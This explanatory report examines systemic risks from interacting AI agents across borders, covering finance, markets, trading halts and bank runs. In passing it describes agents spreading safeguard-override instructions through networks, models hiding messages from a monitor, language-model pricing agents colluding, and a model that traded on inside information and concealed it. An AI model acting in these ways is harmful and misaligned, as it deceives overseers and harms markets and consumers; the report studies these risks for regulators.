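# Systemic risks from interacting AI agents across borders: finance, infrastructure and information

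## What makes an AI risk multi-agent, systemic and cross-border

Systemic risk from interacting AI agents is the possibility that agents run by different organisations affect one another in ways that stop a market, power grid or other shared system from working. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools with little human direction. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code. An agent's owner can test it and switch it off, but no single owner controls the effects that different owners' agents have on one another, and when those effects cross a border, no single government oversees them either. Research on these risks borrows from finance, where the idea of systemic risk began, and from game theory and the study of networks.

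### Agents and multi-agent systems

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how a large language model (a program that has learned from a vast body of text to generate more) plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool and returns the outcome, and the model plans again. The report does not count a program without that loop as an agent. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, similarly defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

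Other researchers use the word "agent" much more loosely. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, count heating controllers, people and whole organisations as agents. The difference matters for evidence because much of what researchers know about interacting programs comes from trading and pricing software that follows fixed rules or learns one narrow task. Those results apply to language-model agents only to the extent that the same mechanism is at work.

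A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. They can do so through a message, a request from one program to another, or a file that both read and change. Two AI office assistants that edit the same calendar for different employees form a multi-agent system, even if neither developer knew of the other.

### Systemic risk in finance and in EU law

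Darius and colleagues describe systemic risk in finance as the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market. A bank can fail and ruin its shareholders without causing such a collapse. In other sectors, systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, not just one firm or device within it.

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk differently. Article 3 ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain.

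People in finance look for systemic risk in the connections between institutions, whereas the Act starts from one model and places duties on the company that provides it. A risk may therefore count as systemic under one approach but not the other. Thousands of cheap trading agents, none of them running on a leading model, might bring down a market, but that would be hard to call a systemic risk under the Act's wording. A leading model that helped people make weapons could count under the Act even if no market or grid had failed.

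The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses "systemic risks" in another sense. Its chapter on systemic risks covers labour markets and human autonomy, while interacting agents are discussed under malfunctions. Searching these documents for "systemic risk" will therefore turn up quite different subjects.

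### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving conventions. One learned the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned the Indian rule of pulling to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, even though each driver was correct under the rule it had learned. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Two AI systems that pass their tests in different countries could fail in the same way when they interact.

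This taxonomy uses "conflict" broadly, for any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In the GovSim benchmark, Piatti and colleagues had groups of language-model agents jointly manage a fishery, a pasture or a pollution problem. Of the 15 models tested, even the most advanced kept the shared resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs.

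Collusion is cooperation that benefits agents or their owners at the expense of others, with or without an explicit agreement. Adaptive pricing software spread among German petrol stations from 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their prices to collude. However, we cannot tell from the margins how the programs arrived at higher prices, and the software was much simpler than a language-model agent.

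The authors expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at serving its owner against everyone else. They add seven risk factors, which can contribute to any of these failures:

- Information asymmetries: an agent that holds facts another lacks can deceive it, or the two can miss a bargain that would have served both.
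- Network effects: a small change in one agent or one connection can change how a whole network behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and commercial choice can favour aggressive or deceptive agents, for instance where developers reward an agent for beating its rivals.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can enter runaway loops or become unpredictable.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises lose deals that would help both sides, while agents that can bind themselves irrevocably can also issue threats.
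- Emergent agency: a group of harmless systems can acquire abilities or goals that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: connected agents give attackers openings that a lone agent does not, such as a compromised agent that passes malicious instructions to its neighbours.

### Four routes to system-wide harm

An interaction between two agents can go wrong without affecting the wider system. Harm on the scale of a market or a power grid can arise in four ways, which need different remedies.

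Correlated behaviour means many agents acting alike at the same time because they share a model, data, rules or a trigger, even if they never exchange messages. Hammond and colleagues point out that training a leading model costs so much that few companies can do it, so agents that look diverse may run on a handful of models and share their flaws. Reid and colleagues note that members of a human workforce think independently, whereas a flaw in one agent's specification recurs in every copy. Using more varied underlying models reduces this correlation, but cutting the links between agents does not.

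A feedback loop is a process in which agents' actions change the signal they then react to. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon, each resetting its price in response to the other, drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. If one seller always charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's, each full round multiplies both prices by *ab*, and they grow without limit whenever *ab* exceeds 1. If, for example, one seller undercuts by 1 per cent and the other marks up by 25 per cent, prices rise more than eightfold in ten rounds, though neither rule looks absurd by itself. An enforced pause is the obvious way to interrupt such a loop, and one took effect during the American flash crash of 2010.

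A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part overloads, misleads or cuts off the next. Gu and colleagues simulated networks of up to a million agents that could read images, and planted one doctored picture carrying instructions that override an agent's safeguards. The agents then passed those instructions on in routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the entire network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of compromised agents doubles every round, for example, twenty rounds are enough to reach a million. Barriers between parts of a network can contain this spread, but only if they are already in place.

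Deliberate coordination covers agents that work together towards a harmful end, whether an operator directs them to or they learn to do so themselves. Reid and colleagues stress that words such as "collude" describe behaviour and its effects, and do not imply human-like intent. Monitoring the agents' messages is the natural defence, but it can miss hidden messages. Motwani and colleagues had one model hide a message in innocent-looking text for another model to decode, while an equally capable model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 per cent of the time. That model is several generations old, and in the same experiments more powerful models hid messages better than weaker ones.

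Systemic risk can arise in more than one way within the same system. Darius and colleagues imagined a smart grid in which agents trading electricity might herd into volatile trading, collude tacitly on prices, produce chaotic market movements or develop their own means of communication. In a second scenario, set in social welfare, interacting agents drift into an implicit form of social scoring. These scenarios can help regulators find mechanisms they might otherwise overlook, but they are not evidence that any grid or welfare office has failed in this way.

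### What a test of one agent leaves out

Developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, and a small calculation shows how much that can hide. Suppose that *n* agents each fail on a given day with probability *p*, and that the failures of any two agents have correlation *r*. Write 1 for an agent that fails and 0 for one that does not. Each of these variables has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The variance of a sum adds up the *n* variances and the covariances of all *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the number of failures is

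*np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The mean is *np* and does not depend on *r*. With 100 agents and a failure probability of 1 per cent:

| Correlation *r* | Mean number of failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 |

If a hundred agents each fail on one day in a hundred, and do so independently, ten or more will fail on the same day about once in 13 million days. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all hundred will fail together on one day in a hundred. A hospital or a payment network can usually work around one broken agent, but it may have no way to work around a hundred at once.

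Testing a single agent, however long the test runs, can estimate *p* but not *r*, because *r* describes pairs of agents. Even a small *r* can matter. Suppose ten unrelated models each run ten of the hundred agents, and all the agents on one model fail together. The average correlation across all pairs is only 9/99, or about 0.09, but the standard deviation of the number of failures is about three times what it would be if the agents were independent.

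The formula covers only correlated behaviour. In a cascade or feedback loop, an agent's probability of failure changes as other agents fail, and testing an agent in isolation cannot measure that change. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that single-agent safety evaluations cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or information leaks between agents.

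### Three senses of cross-border

A risk is cross-border if its harm, cause or means of control lies in more than one country. People often conflate these three, but they can occur separately.

An AI risk is cross-border if agents in one country disrupt a market or grid that another country depends on. It is also cross-border if the cause lies abroad, for example if a faulty update from a foreign supplier makes domestic agents fail, even if every victim lives in the same town. The same is true if only a foreign developer, cloud company or government can stop the harm by withdrawing the model, closing the account or shutting down the server.

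A hospital that downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own machines imports a possible cause of failure, but it can still shut down its copy. If it instead rents the model through a foreign cloud service, it can disconnect its own agents but cannot repair the model or stop the other agents that run on it.

Reid and colleagues describe a similar loss of control when agents belong to different organisations. An organisation that governs every agent can change any of them. When several organisations share a platform, each controls its own agents and relies on common rules for the others. The open internet has no central authority, and many of the remaining controls need collective action. These tiers do not address states, but a similar problem arises when the organisations are in different countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides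 responsibility for agents among developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source communities, and concludes that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

### How far deployment has gone

Systems designed for one firm's agents to work with another's are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that two uses dominated by mid-2026. Inside organisations, agents write code, do research or organise schedules, and people or software can check the results. Agents that deal with outsiders have tightly limited jobs, such as pulling information out of submitted documents or answering customers from approved material. Deliberate coordination among agents "is rare", apart from coding tools in which one agent hands subtasks to several others. Agents also come into contact unplanned, through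 shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents have begun to use companies' services. Reid and colleagues spoke to a selection of organisations and ran no survey, so they describe current practice without giving percentages.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions, including 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions. The fieldwork took place between October 2025 and January 2026 (Digital Today, 2026). Of the fintechs and traditional institutions, 52 per cent reported active adoption of agentic AI, though 29 per cent were running pilots and only 23 per cent had gone further. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the 52 per cent as "already experimenting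 with agentic AI", which seems fairer. A firm that uses agents in its back office may have none that deal with another firm's agents.

Shared suppliers, by contrast, are already common. In the same survey, 76 per cent of industry respondents used OpenAI's models and 57 per cent used Google's, while the three largest cloud providers served more than 80 per cent. Correlated behaviour requires only this kind of common dependency, where many organisations rely on one component at once. Among regulators, 43 per cent named concentration as a concern, compared with 28 per cent of firms. These figures do not give a value for *r*, because two banks that both use OpenAI may use different models for different tasks, and only some of those uses involve agents.

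### How strong the evidence is

Bengio and colleagues treat interaction between agents as a source of failure. They give the example of a system for reviewing research, in which a lead agent splits a question among several subagents that work in parallel. This saves time but lets errors pass from one agent to another and grow. Agents may also miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude, and agents that share a base model or tools may fail together. In February 2026, they judged that empirical evidence on how often this happens in deployed systems "remains limited". Their table of documented reliability problems contains one multi-agent example, in which agents mismanaged a shared resource because individual incentives ran against the common good.

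Researchers have studied groups of interacting programs for decades, but Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear how far that work applies to agents that run on language models. A thin record of failures among interacting agents could mean that such failures are rare, or that few people can see them, since methods for automatically recording what agents do to one another are still being researched.

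## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and experiments with AI traders

Financial markets have the longest record of programs with different owners reacting to one another within seconds. The best-documented failure is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour. The programs involved were simple and followed rules that people had written in advance; they were not AI agents. The crash still matters for AI agents because it shows a feedback loop and a cascade in a real market, with events recorded to the second. Evidence about traders that learn, or that run on language models, comes almost entirely from simulations, and their results conflict.

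### The crash of 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The 2010 flash crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that trades on an exchange in Chicago and whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. High-frequency traders run programs that buy and sell this contract many times a second and try to hold very little of it at once. Arbitrageurs buy futures and sell the matching shares, or the reverse, when the two prices diverge. Fundamental buyers and sellers, such as pension funds, trade because they want to own the asset or get rid of it.

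*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and share-market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructs the crash. Worry about Greek debt had unsettled markets that day, and by 2:30 in the afternoon, New York time, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down by about 2.5 per cent. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The company had sold on this scale before, using manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts had then taken more than five hours, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

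High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, alongside arbitrageurs and fundamental buyers. Around 2:41 the high-frequency traders began to sell these contracts, so they were competing with the fund for buyers. In the next four minutes the futures fell by about 3 per cent, according to the summary of the regulators' report in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which lowered the price of the largest fund tracking the index by 3 per cent too.

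By 2:45 hardly anyone except high-frequency traders was buying. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent in those fifteen seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, puts the day's low of 1,056 at the same second. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

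The pause covered only the futures. In New York, many firms that normally quote prices for individual shares had systems that stopped automatically after a sudden fall, and some of the people in charge chose to stay out of the market. Orders to trade at any price were then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to honour, so a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and about $1 trillion in market value was briefly lost, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices were back near their earlier levels by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

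*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a commentary from the day after the report appeared, identifies the loop behind the first phase. The program sold a fixed share of recent volume, but its own sales raised that volume and so made it sell faster. A rough calculation shows how much the reselling mattered. Suppose that other business produces a volume of *B* contracts each minute, and that every contract the program sells changes hands *k* more times among fast traders. If last minute's volume was *V*, this minute's is

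*B* + 0.09(1 + *k*)*V*.

While 0.09(1 + *k*) stays below 1, volume settles at *B*/[1 − 0.09(1 + *k*)]. This is 1.1 times *B* with no reselling, 2.2 times *B* with five resales per contract, and 100 times *B* with ten. Once 0.09(1 + *k*) reaches 1, volume grows until the fund runs out of contracts to sell. The calculation ignores prices, and *k* must have varied from minute to minute. Still, an instruction to make up no more than 9 per cent of the market's volume does not limit how many contracts the program sells in a minute.

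### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staffs traced the chain of events back to the large sell order. The order cannot fully explain the crash, because the program was designed to make up only about 9 per cent of trading, and the company had previously spread a sale of the same size over hours without much disruption. The speed of the sale and the lack of buyers that afternoon seem to have mattered more than its size.

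Many people blamed high-frequency traders instead. In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a presentation of research on the exchange's own trade records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause it, because they traded on 6 May as they had on the three previous days, with small holdings and high volume.

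Each program behaved normally and the market failed anyway, so an inspector who had tested them all on 5 May, the day before the crash, would have found nothing wrong.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his family's home in west London, with manipulating the E-Mini market, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. They said his software placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, to make other traders think there were many sellers. He had used it for more than two hours on 6 May and turned it off a few minutes before the steepest fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. His plea did not establish how much he contributed to the crash. He had spoofed on many other days without setting off a crash, and the 2010 report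 does not mention him.

However much he contributed to the crash, the case shows that the cause of a harm can be in a different country from the harm itself. His orders reached Chicago in a fraction of a second, but the American authorities took almost five years to charge him, and then needed the British police to arrest him and the British courts to approve his extradition.

### An experiment on herding

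Programs like those of 2010 can only follow their rules, but a language model can weigh news, prices and other traders' behaviour in ways its owner never specified. Some of the text it learned from was also written by people caught up in a speculative mania, so it is unclear whether such a model would copy a crowd.

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this by repeating an earlier experiment with language models in place of people. In the original study, published by Cipriani and Guarino in 2009, 32 finance professionals in London traded in groups of eight. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon, all of which are old by the standards of late 2026.

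The asset in the experiment is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time in random order, and each can buy one unit, sell one or pass. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70 per cent of the time. A formula updates the price after each trade. Traders say in advance what they would do for each colour, so anyone who gives the same answer for both is ignoring the signal. Herding means ignoring the signal to follow the majority.

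Hansen and Lee ran the market under different pricing rules. Under one set, the price fully reflects every trade, and traders always do best by following their own signals. Under another, the pricing formula assumes only a 15 per cent chance that there is any news to trade on, so the price moves slowly and copying others can be profitable.

Two purchases in a row show why. In the pricing formula, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 1.17, so after two purchases the odds are roughly 1.4 to 1 and the price is about 58. The informed trader knows that there is news, so for that trader each purchase multiplies the odds by about 2.26. A bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. After two purchases, an informed trader with a bad signal should calculate odds of 2.26² × 3/7, or about 2.2 to 1, which makes the asset worth 69 on average. That is more than the price, so the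 trader should buy despite the bad signal.

The table gives the share of decisions of each kind, in per cent.

| Decision | People, full price adjustment | AI agents, full price adjustment | People, sluggish price | AI agents, sluggish price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal either way | 46 | 61 | 51 | 97 |
| Followed one colour, passed on the other | 20 | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Same trade whatever the signal | 19 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
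| Passed whatever the signal | 12 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Traded against the signal both ways | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents never herded. They sometimes ignored their signals under full price adjustment, but always to trade against the majority. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could reduce bubbles.

The agents' explanations make that result less comforting. In nearly two thirds of them, the agent valued the asset at 70 or 30 from its own signal alone, ignoring the trading history. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 after a run of sales because it valued the asset at 30, missing what those sales implied. With the sluggish price, copying others would have been the better choice in 37 per cent of decisions, but the agents never did so. Hansen and Lee use "rational" as a label for following one's own signal, even though doing so often lost money.

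When the researchers told the agents at each step whether herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47 per cent of decisions when the price adjusted slowly. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's play money. The share of decisions in which herding was profitable rose from 37 to 82 per cent, presumably because each agent that joined the crowd gave the next more reason to join. Real traders don't get a prompt like that, but a firm that puts an agent on a trading desk will tune it for profit as best it can, and I would not expect the figure of zero to hold after that tuning.

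Relabelling the signals with green for good news and red for bad made little difference, but reversing the colours led to outright errors in a quarter of all decisions. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four models, was unaffected. An average across models hides the risk in a market, where every agent running on Claude 3.5 would have failed at the same moment and in the same direction.

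The design also builds in diversity that real markets may lack. With the sluggish price, three of the four models followed their signals in every decision, so copies of the same model traded differently only because the experiment had given them different signals. If they had all received the same signal, they would all have placed the same order, without any of them herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. Hansen and Lee deliberately leave this problem of uniform models aside, say that they are not modelling a realistic market, and describe the implications for financial stability as speculative.

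Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* studies agents that look up information before they decide. As the title indicates, agents whose sources overlap tend to herd. In 2013, trading programs reacted together to a false news report, and American shares briefly fell.

### Bubbles and markets that mix models

Researchers also study whether AI traders create price bubbles. In a common version of the experiment, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5 per cent. The average dividend is 0.7, so the share is worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, the price at which it earns the same as cash. Groups of people regularly push the price well above 14 before it crashes.

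Henning and colleagues ran an experiment of this type with language models in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025). Some of their markets contained copies of one model, while others contained several different models. The agents generally priced the asset close to its true value and produced only slight bubbles. As Hansen and Lee point out, though, these agents had all the figures they needed to calculate that value. The experiment tests whether a model will do the calculation and keep to the result when trading, but the true value of real shares can't be calculated this way.

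Two papers from 2026 are less reassuring. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, language-model traders sold winning investments too early and held on to losing ones, as human investors do, and they expected recent price movements to continue. These habits measurably affected the stability of the simulated market. The agents also acted very directly on their expectations. People often expect prices to rise and do nothing about it, so the same mistaken belief could move more money when an agent holds it. *Machine Spirits* concludes that markets with language-model traders can behave in many different ways, and that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form.

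These papers differ in their models, markets and instructions, so they should not be read as a trend from calm to unstable. Instructions alone can change agents' behavior a great deal. *Dissecting AI Trading* describes the agents' habits as highly programmable and proposes guardrails in the prompt. That could help a firm that wants a steadier trader, but it also means a regulator cannot tell from a model's name how a market full of its copies will behave. The paper leaves open what happens when AI and human traders share a market, which is the case regulators will face.

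### Programs that learn to collude

Traders or sellers can collude without communicating if they meet repeatedly and each can respond to what the other did last time. In a standard pricing model, two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, offer similar products to customers who can also choose to buy nothing. Under ordinary competition, both charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per potential customer. If both charge 1.92, they earn 0.34 each. A seller who then undercuts to 1.66 earns 0.41 until the other reacts.

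Suppose the other reacts by going back to the competitive price for good. The undercutter has gained 0.07 once and loses 0.12 in every later round. If a seller values profit in the next round at *d* times profit in this one, keeping the price high is the better plan whenever

0.34/(1 − *d*) ≥ 0.41 + 0.22*d*/(1 − *d*),

which works out at a *d* of roughly 0.4 or more. That is not a demanding condition for a shop that changes its prices every day. Two programs need only learn that undercutting brings retaliation, and neither needs any notion of an agreement.

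Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs can learn to price above the competitive level in repeated markets. They used Q-learning, in which a program starts with no prior knowledge and learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that, in practice, such programs often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them.

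In 2025, Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied the same question in financial trading, using simulated traders that learn from their profits. As Hansen and Lee summarise it, these programs coordinate their trading and earn more than competition would allow. When several traders know something about an asset's value, heavy trading by any one of them moves the price and leaves less profit for everyone, so as a group they earn most by holding back. Dou and colleagues identify two ways the programs come to do this. In one, they learn to punish aggressive trading, much like the sellers above. In the other, they hold back without any strategy, because aggressive trades sometimes lose money by bad luck and the programs all learn in the same way to avoid them. Prices then carry less information than they should. The study used narrow programs in a simulated market and does not show that any real trading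 desk has colluded.

Agents built on language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent could see past prices and sales, and wrote notes to itself for later rounds. The instructions asked for profit and did not mention collusion. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and their notes showed a concern with avoiding price wars. Small changes in wording again affected the results. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

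These markets were small and had steady demand, conditions that make collusion easiest. In the textbook model, where *n* sellers offer identical products and share the market equally, collusion can last only if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. Sellers also find it harder to settle on a price when they differ in patience or in what they can observe. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that such collusion is fragile. The evidence from German petrol stations points the other way, though it comes from much simpler software.

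### Why the experiments disagree

The results differ mostly because the two markets let traders do different things. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each agent trades once per round and a formula sets the price. Agents cannot punish one another, so collusion could not have appeared even if the models were inclined towards it. In the pricing experiment, the sellers have no private signals to ignore, so herding in Hansen and Lee's sense could not have appeared. A bank could run the same model in both kinds of market and get both results.

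The traders' incentives differ as well. A Q-learning program learns only from the rewards its past actions earned. When Hansen and Lee changed the value of their play money from zero to a million pounds per unit, their language models traded much as before. The pricing agents, by contrast, were explicitly told to pursue profit, as a commercial agent would be.

A market in which agents collude can look unusually calm, because colluding sellers hold prices steady and colluding traders hold back. A supervisor who watched only for sharp price movements would miss the collusion. Supervisors therefore cannot treat lower volatility as evidence that agents are competing properly, and they can infer little about the danger of a crash from a finding of collusion.

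### How trading halts work

The main defence against another flash crash is the trading halt, or circuit breaker. An exchange sets a price limit, and its system stops trading automatically when the price crosses it. Some halts cover a single share or contract for seconds or minutes, while others close a whole market. Under American rules in force since 2013, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, unless the fall comes late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

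The safeguard that paused E-Mini trading worked on a finer scale. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a given level, and one such order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The CFTC told a hearing soon after the crash that the exchange's system detects when a chain of these orders would move the price by more than a set amount. It then pauses trading for five to ten seconds. IFM (2011) adds that traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade.

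The five-second pause stopped the price fall by giving buyers time to see the low price and place orders before the next sale went through. It had little effect on the fund's program, which set its pace by the previous minute's volume. The pause can have removed at most a twelfth of that volume, and the program went on selling for another five minutes. A halt therefore depends on someone with a different view being ready to buy, and such buyers might be missing if most traders used the same model.

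### Proposals for markets with AI agents

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that oversees the financial system as a whole, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) set out what regulators might do. They match eleven features of today's AI against five sources of systemic risk: mismatches between short-term funding and long-term assets, common exposures, interconnectedness, lack of substitutes, and leverage. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, while dependence on a few providers and uniformity of models each contribute to four. The exercise shows where to look for risks, but they note that it does not measure the size of any of them.

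Overall, the report concludes that existing tools are probably sufficient if authorities recalibrate them, though it covers developments only up to autumn 2025 and accepts that later ones could require a new approach. Banks might need more capital and more cash on hand, and central banks might need to lend faster and to a wider range of institutions. Labels could show customers when a financial product relies on AI. AI providers could have to bear some of the losses, which the report calls "skin in the game". Rules on insider trading may also need to change, because a language model in a test traded on inside information and then concealed having done so.

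Cecchetti and colleagues expect that authorities may need to apply trading halts more widely and more often, probably with the help of AI, partly to stop a shock before it reaches too many firms. They cite evidence that halts reduce volatility once they take effect, but also that volatility rises sharply as the price approaches the limit that triggers a halt. A trader who expects the market to close has a reason to sell while it is still open. AI agents might do this faster and more uniformly than people, because they can all calculate the distance to the limit from the same published rule.

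In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches". These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as something to explore and did not propose a rule. She said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly.

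A kill switch of this sort would be harder to build than an ordinary circuit breaker, which only has to track prices. To stop trading because models are faulty, an authority would have to tell a malfunction from a sensible reaction to bad news within seconds, and might have to know which model generated which orders. Stopping a justified sell-off would leave investors stuck with assets they had good reason to sell.

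Breeden also suggested that agents' objectives might take account of public policy goals, so that fewer emergencies arise. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate agents in a financial market and find out which design features lead to herding. In April the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

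Even a well-designed halt addresses only some of these dangers. It interrupts a feedback loop and gives people time to find a fault in a program. But if many agents have used the same model to read the same report, they may send the same orders again when the market reopens. Halts also don't prevent collusion, which never triggers a price limit. They apply only to assets traded on an exchange, so they don't cover bank deposits, where Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make runs faster.

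### When one country stops trading and another does not

Halts have a further weakness when the same asset, or a close substitute, trades abroad. An investor who must raise cash and cannot sell at home will sell wherever a market is open. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore say that well-designed rules for a halt should not encourage trading to move to other jurisdictions, but they cite no episode in which a halt had that effect.

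A trading halt on one exchange can sharply increase selling on a smaller one abroad. Suppose four fifths of the selling in a group of shares normally happens on the home exchange and one fifth on a foreign one. If the home exchange halts trading and traders move a quarter of their sell orders abroad, selling on the foreign exchange doubles. If they move all of them, selling there rises to five times its normal level, in a market that may have far fewer buyers. An AI agent with accounts in several countries could move its orders in seconds, whereas a human trader might wait for the halt to end.

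The flash crash is a partial parallel, within one country, to a crash that spreads across borders. Arbitrage spread the fall from futures in Chicago to shares in New York, and the pause in Chicago did not stop individual shares from collapsing in the following minutes. American regulators oversaw both markets and afterwards extended trading halts to individual shares, but no single authority can impose a matching rule across countries.

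Regulators could agree to halt trading together. This would stop sellers from moving abroad, but it would also close markets in countries where nothing had gone wrong, to investors who might need their money that day. That drawback would matter less if the fault lay in a model used everywhere rather than in one exchange, because there might be no healthy market to protect. Breeden names common technology as one way the effects of AI can cross borders. The companies that could repair such a model are mostly outside the EU and, as Cecchetti and colleagues point out, beyond the reach of its financial supervisors.

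## AI agents that move deposits and the speed of bank runs

An exchange can halt trading within seconds, but customers can usually keep withdrawing money from a bank until it runs out of cash or the authorities close it. Some customers now give AI agents access to their accounts. An agent that compares interest rates and reads the news could move its owner's savings while the owner sleeps, and if thousands of agents did so at once, a bank might fail before its managers understood why. No such run has been reported. The concern is based on economic theory, a 2023 bank run that involved no agents, and early reports from banks of software trying to use customers' accounts.

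### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, often for years, but promises to repay each depositor on demand. It can keep that promise as long as only a few ask at a time. If many ask at once, it has to sell loans and bonds quickly, for less than they would normally fetch, and the losses can ruin a bank that was sound before the withdrawals began.

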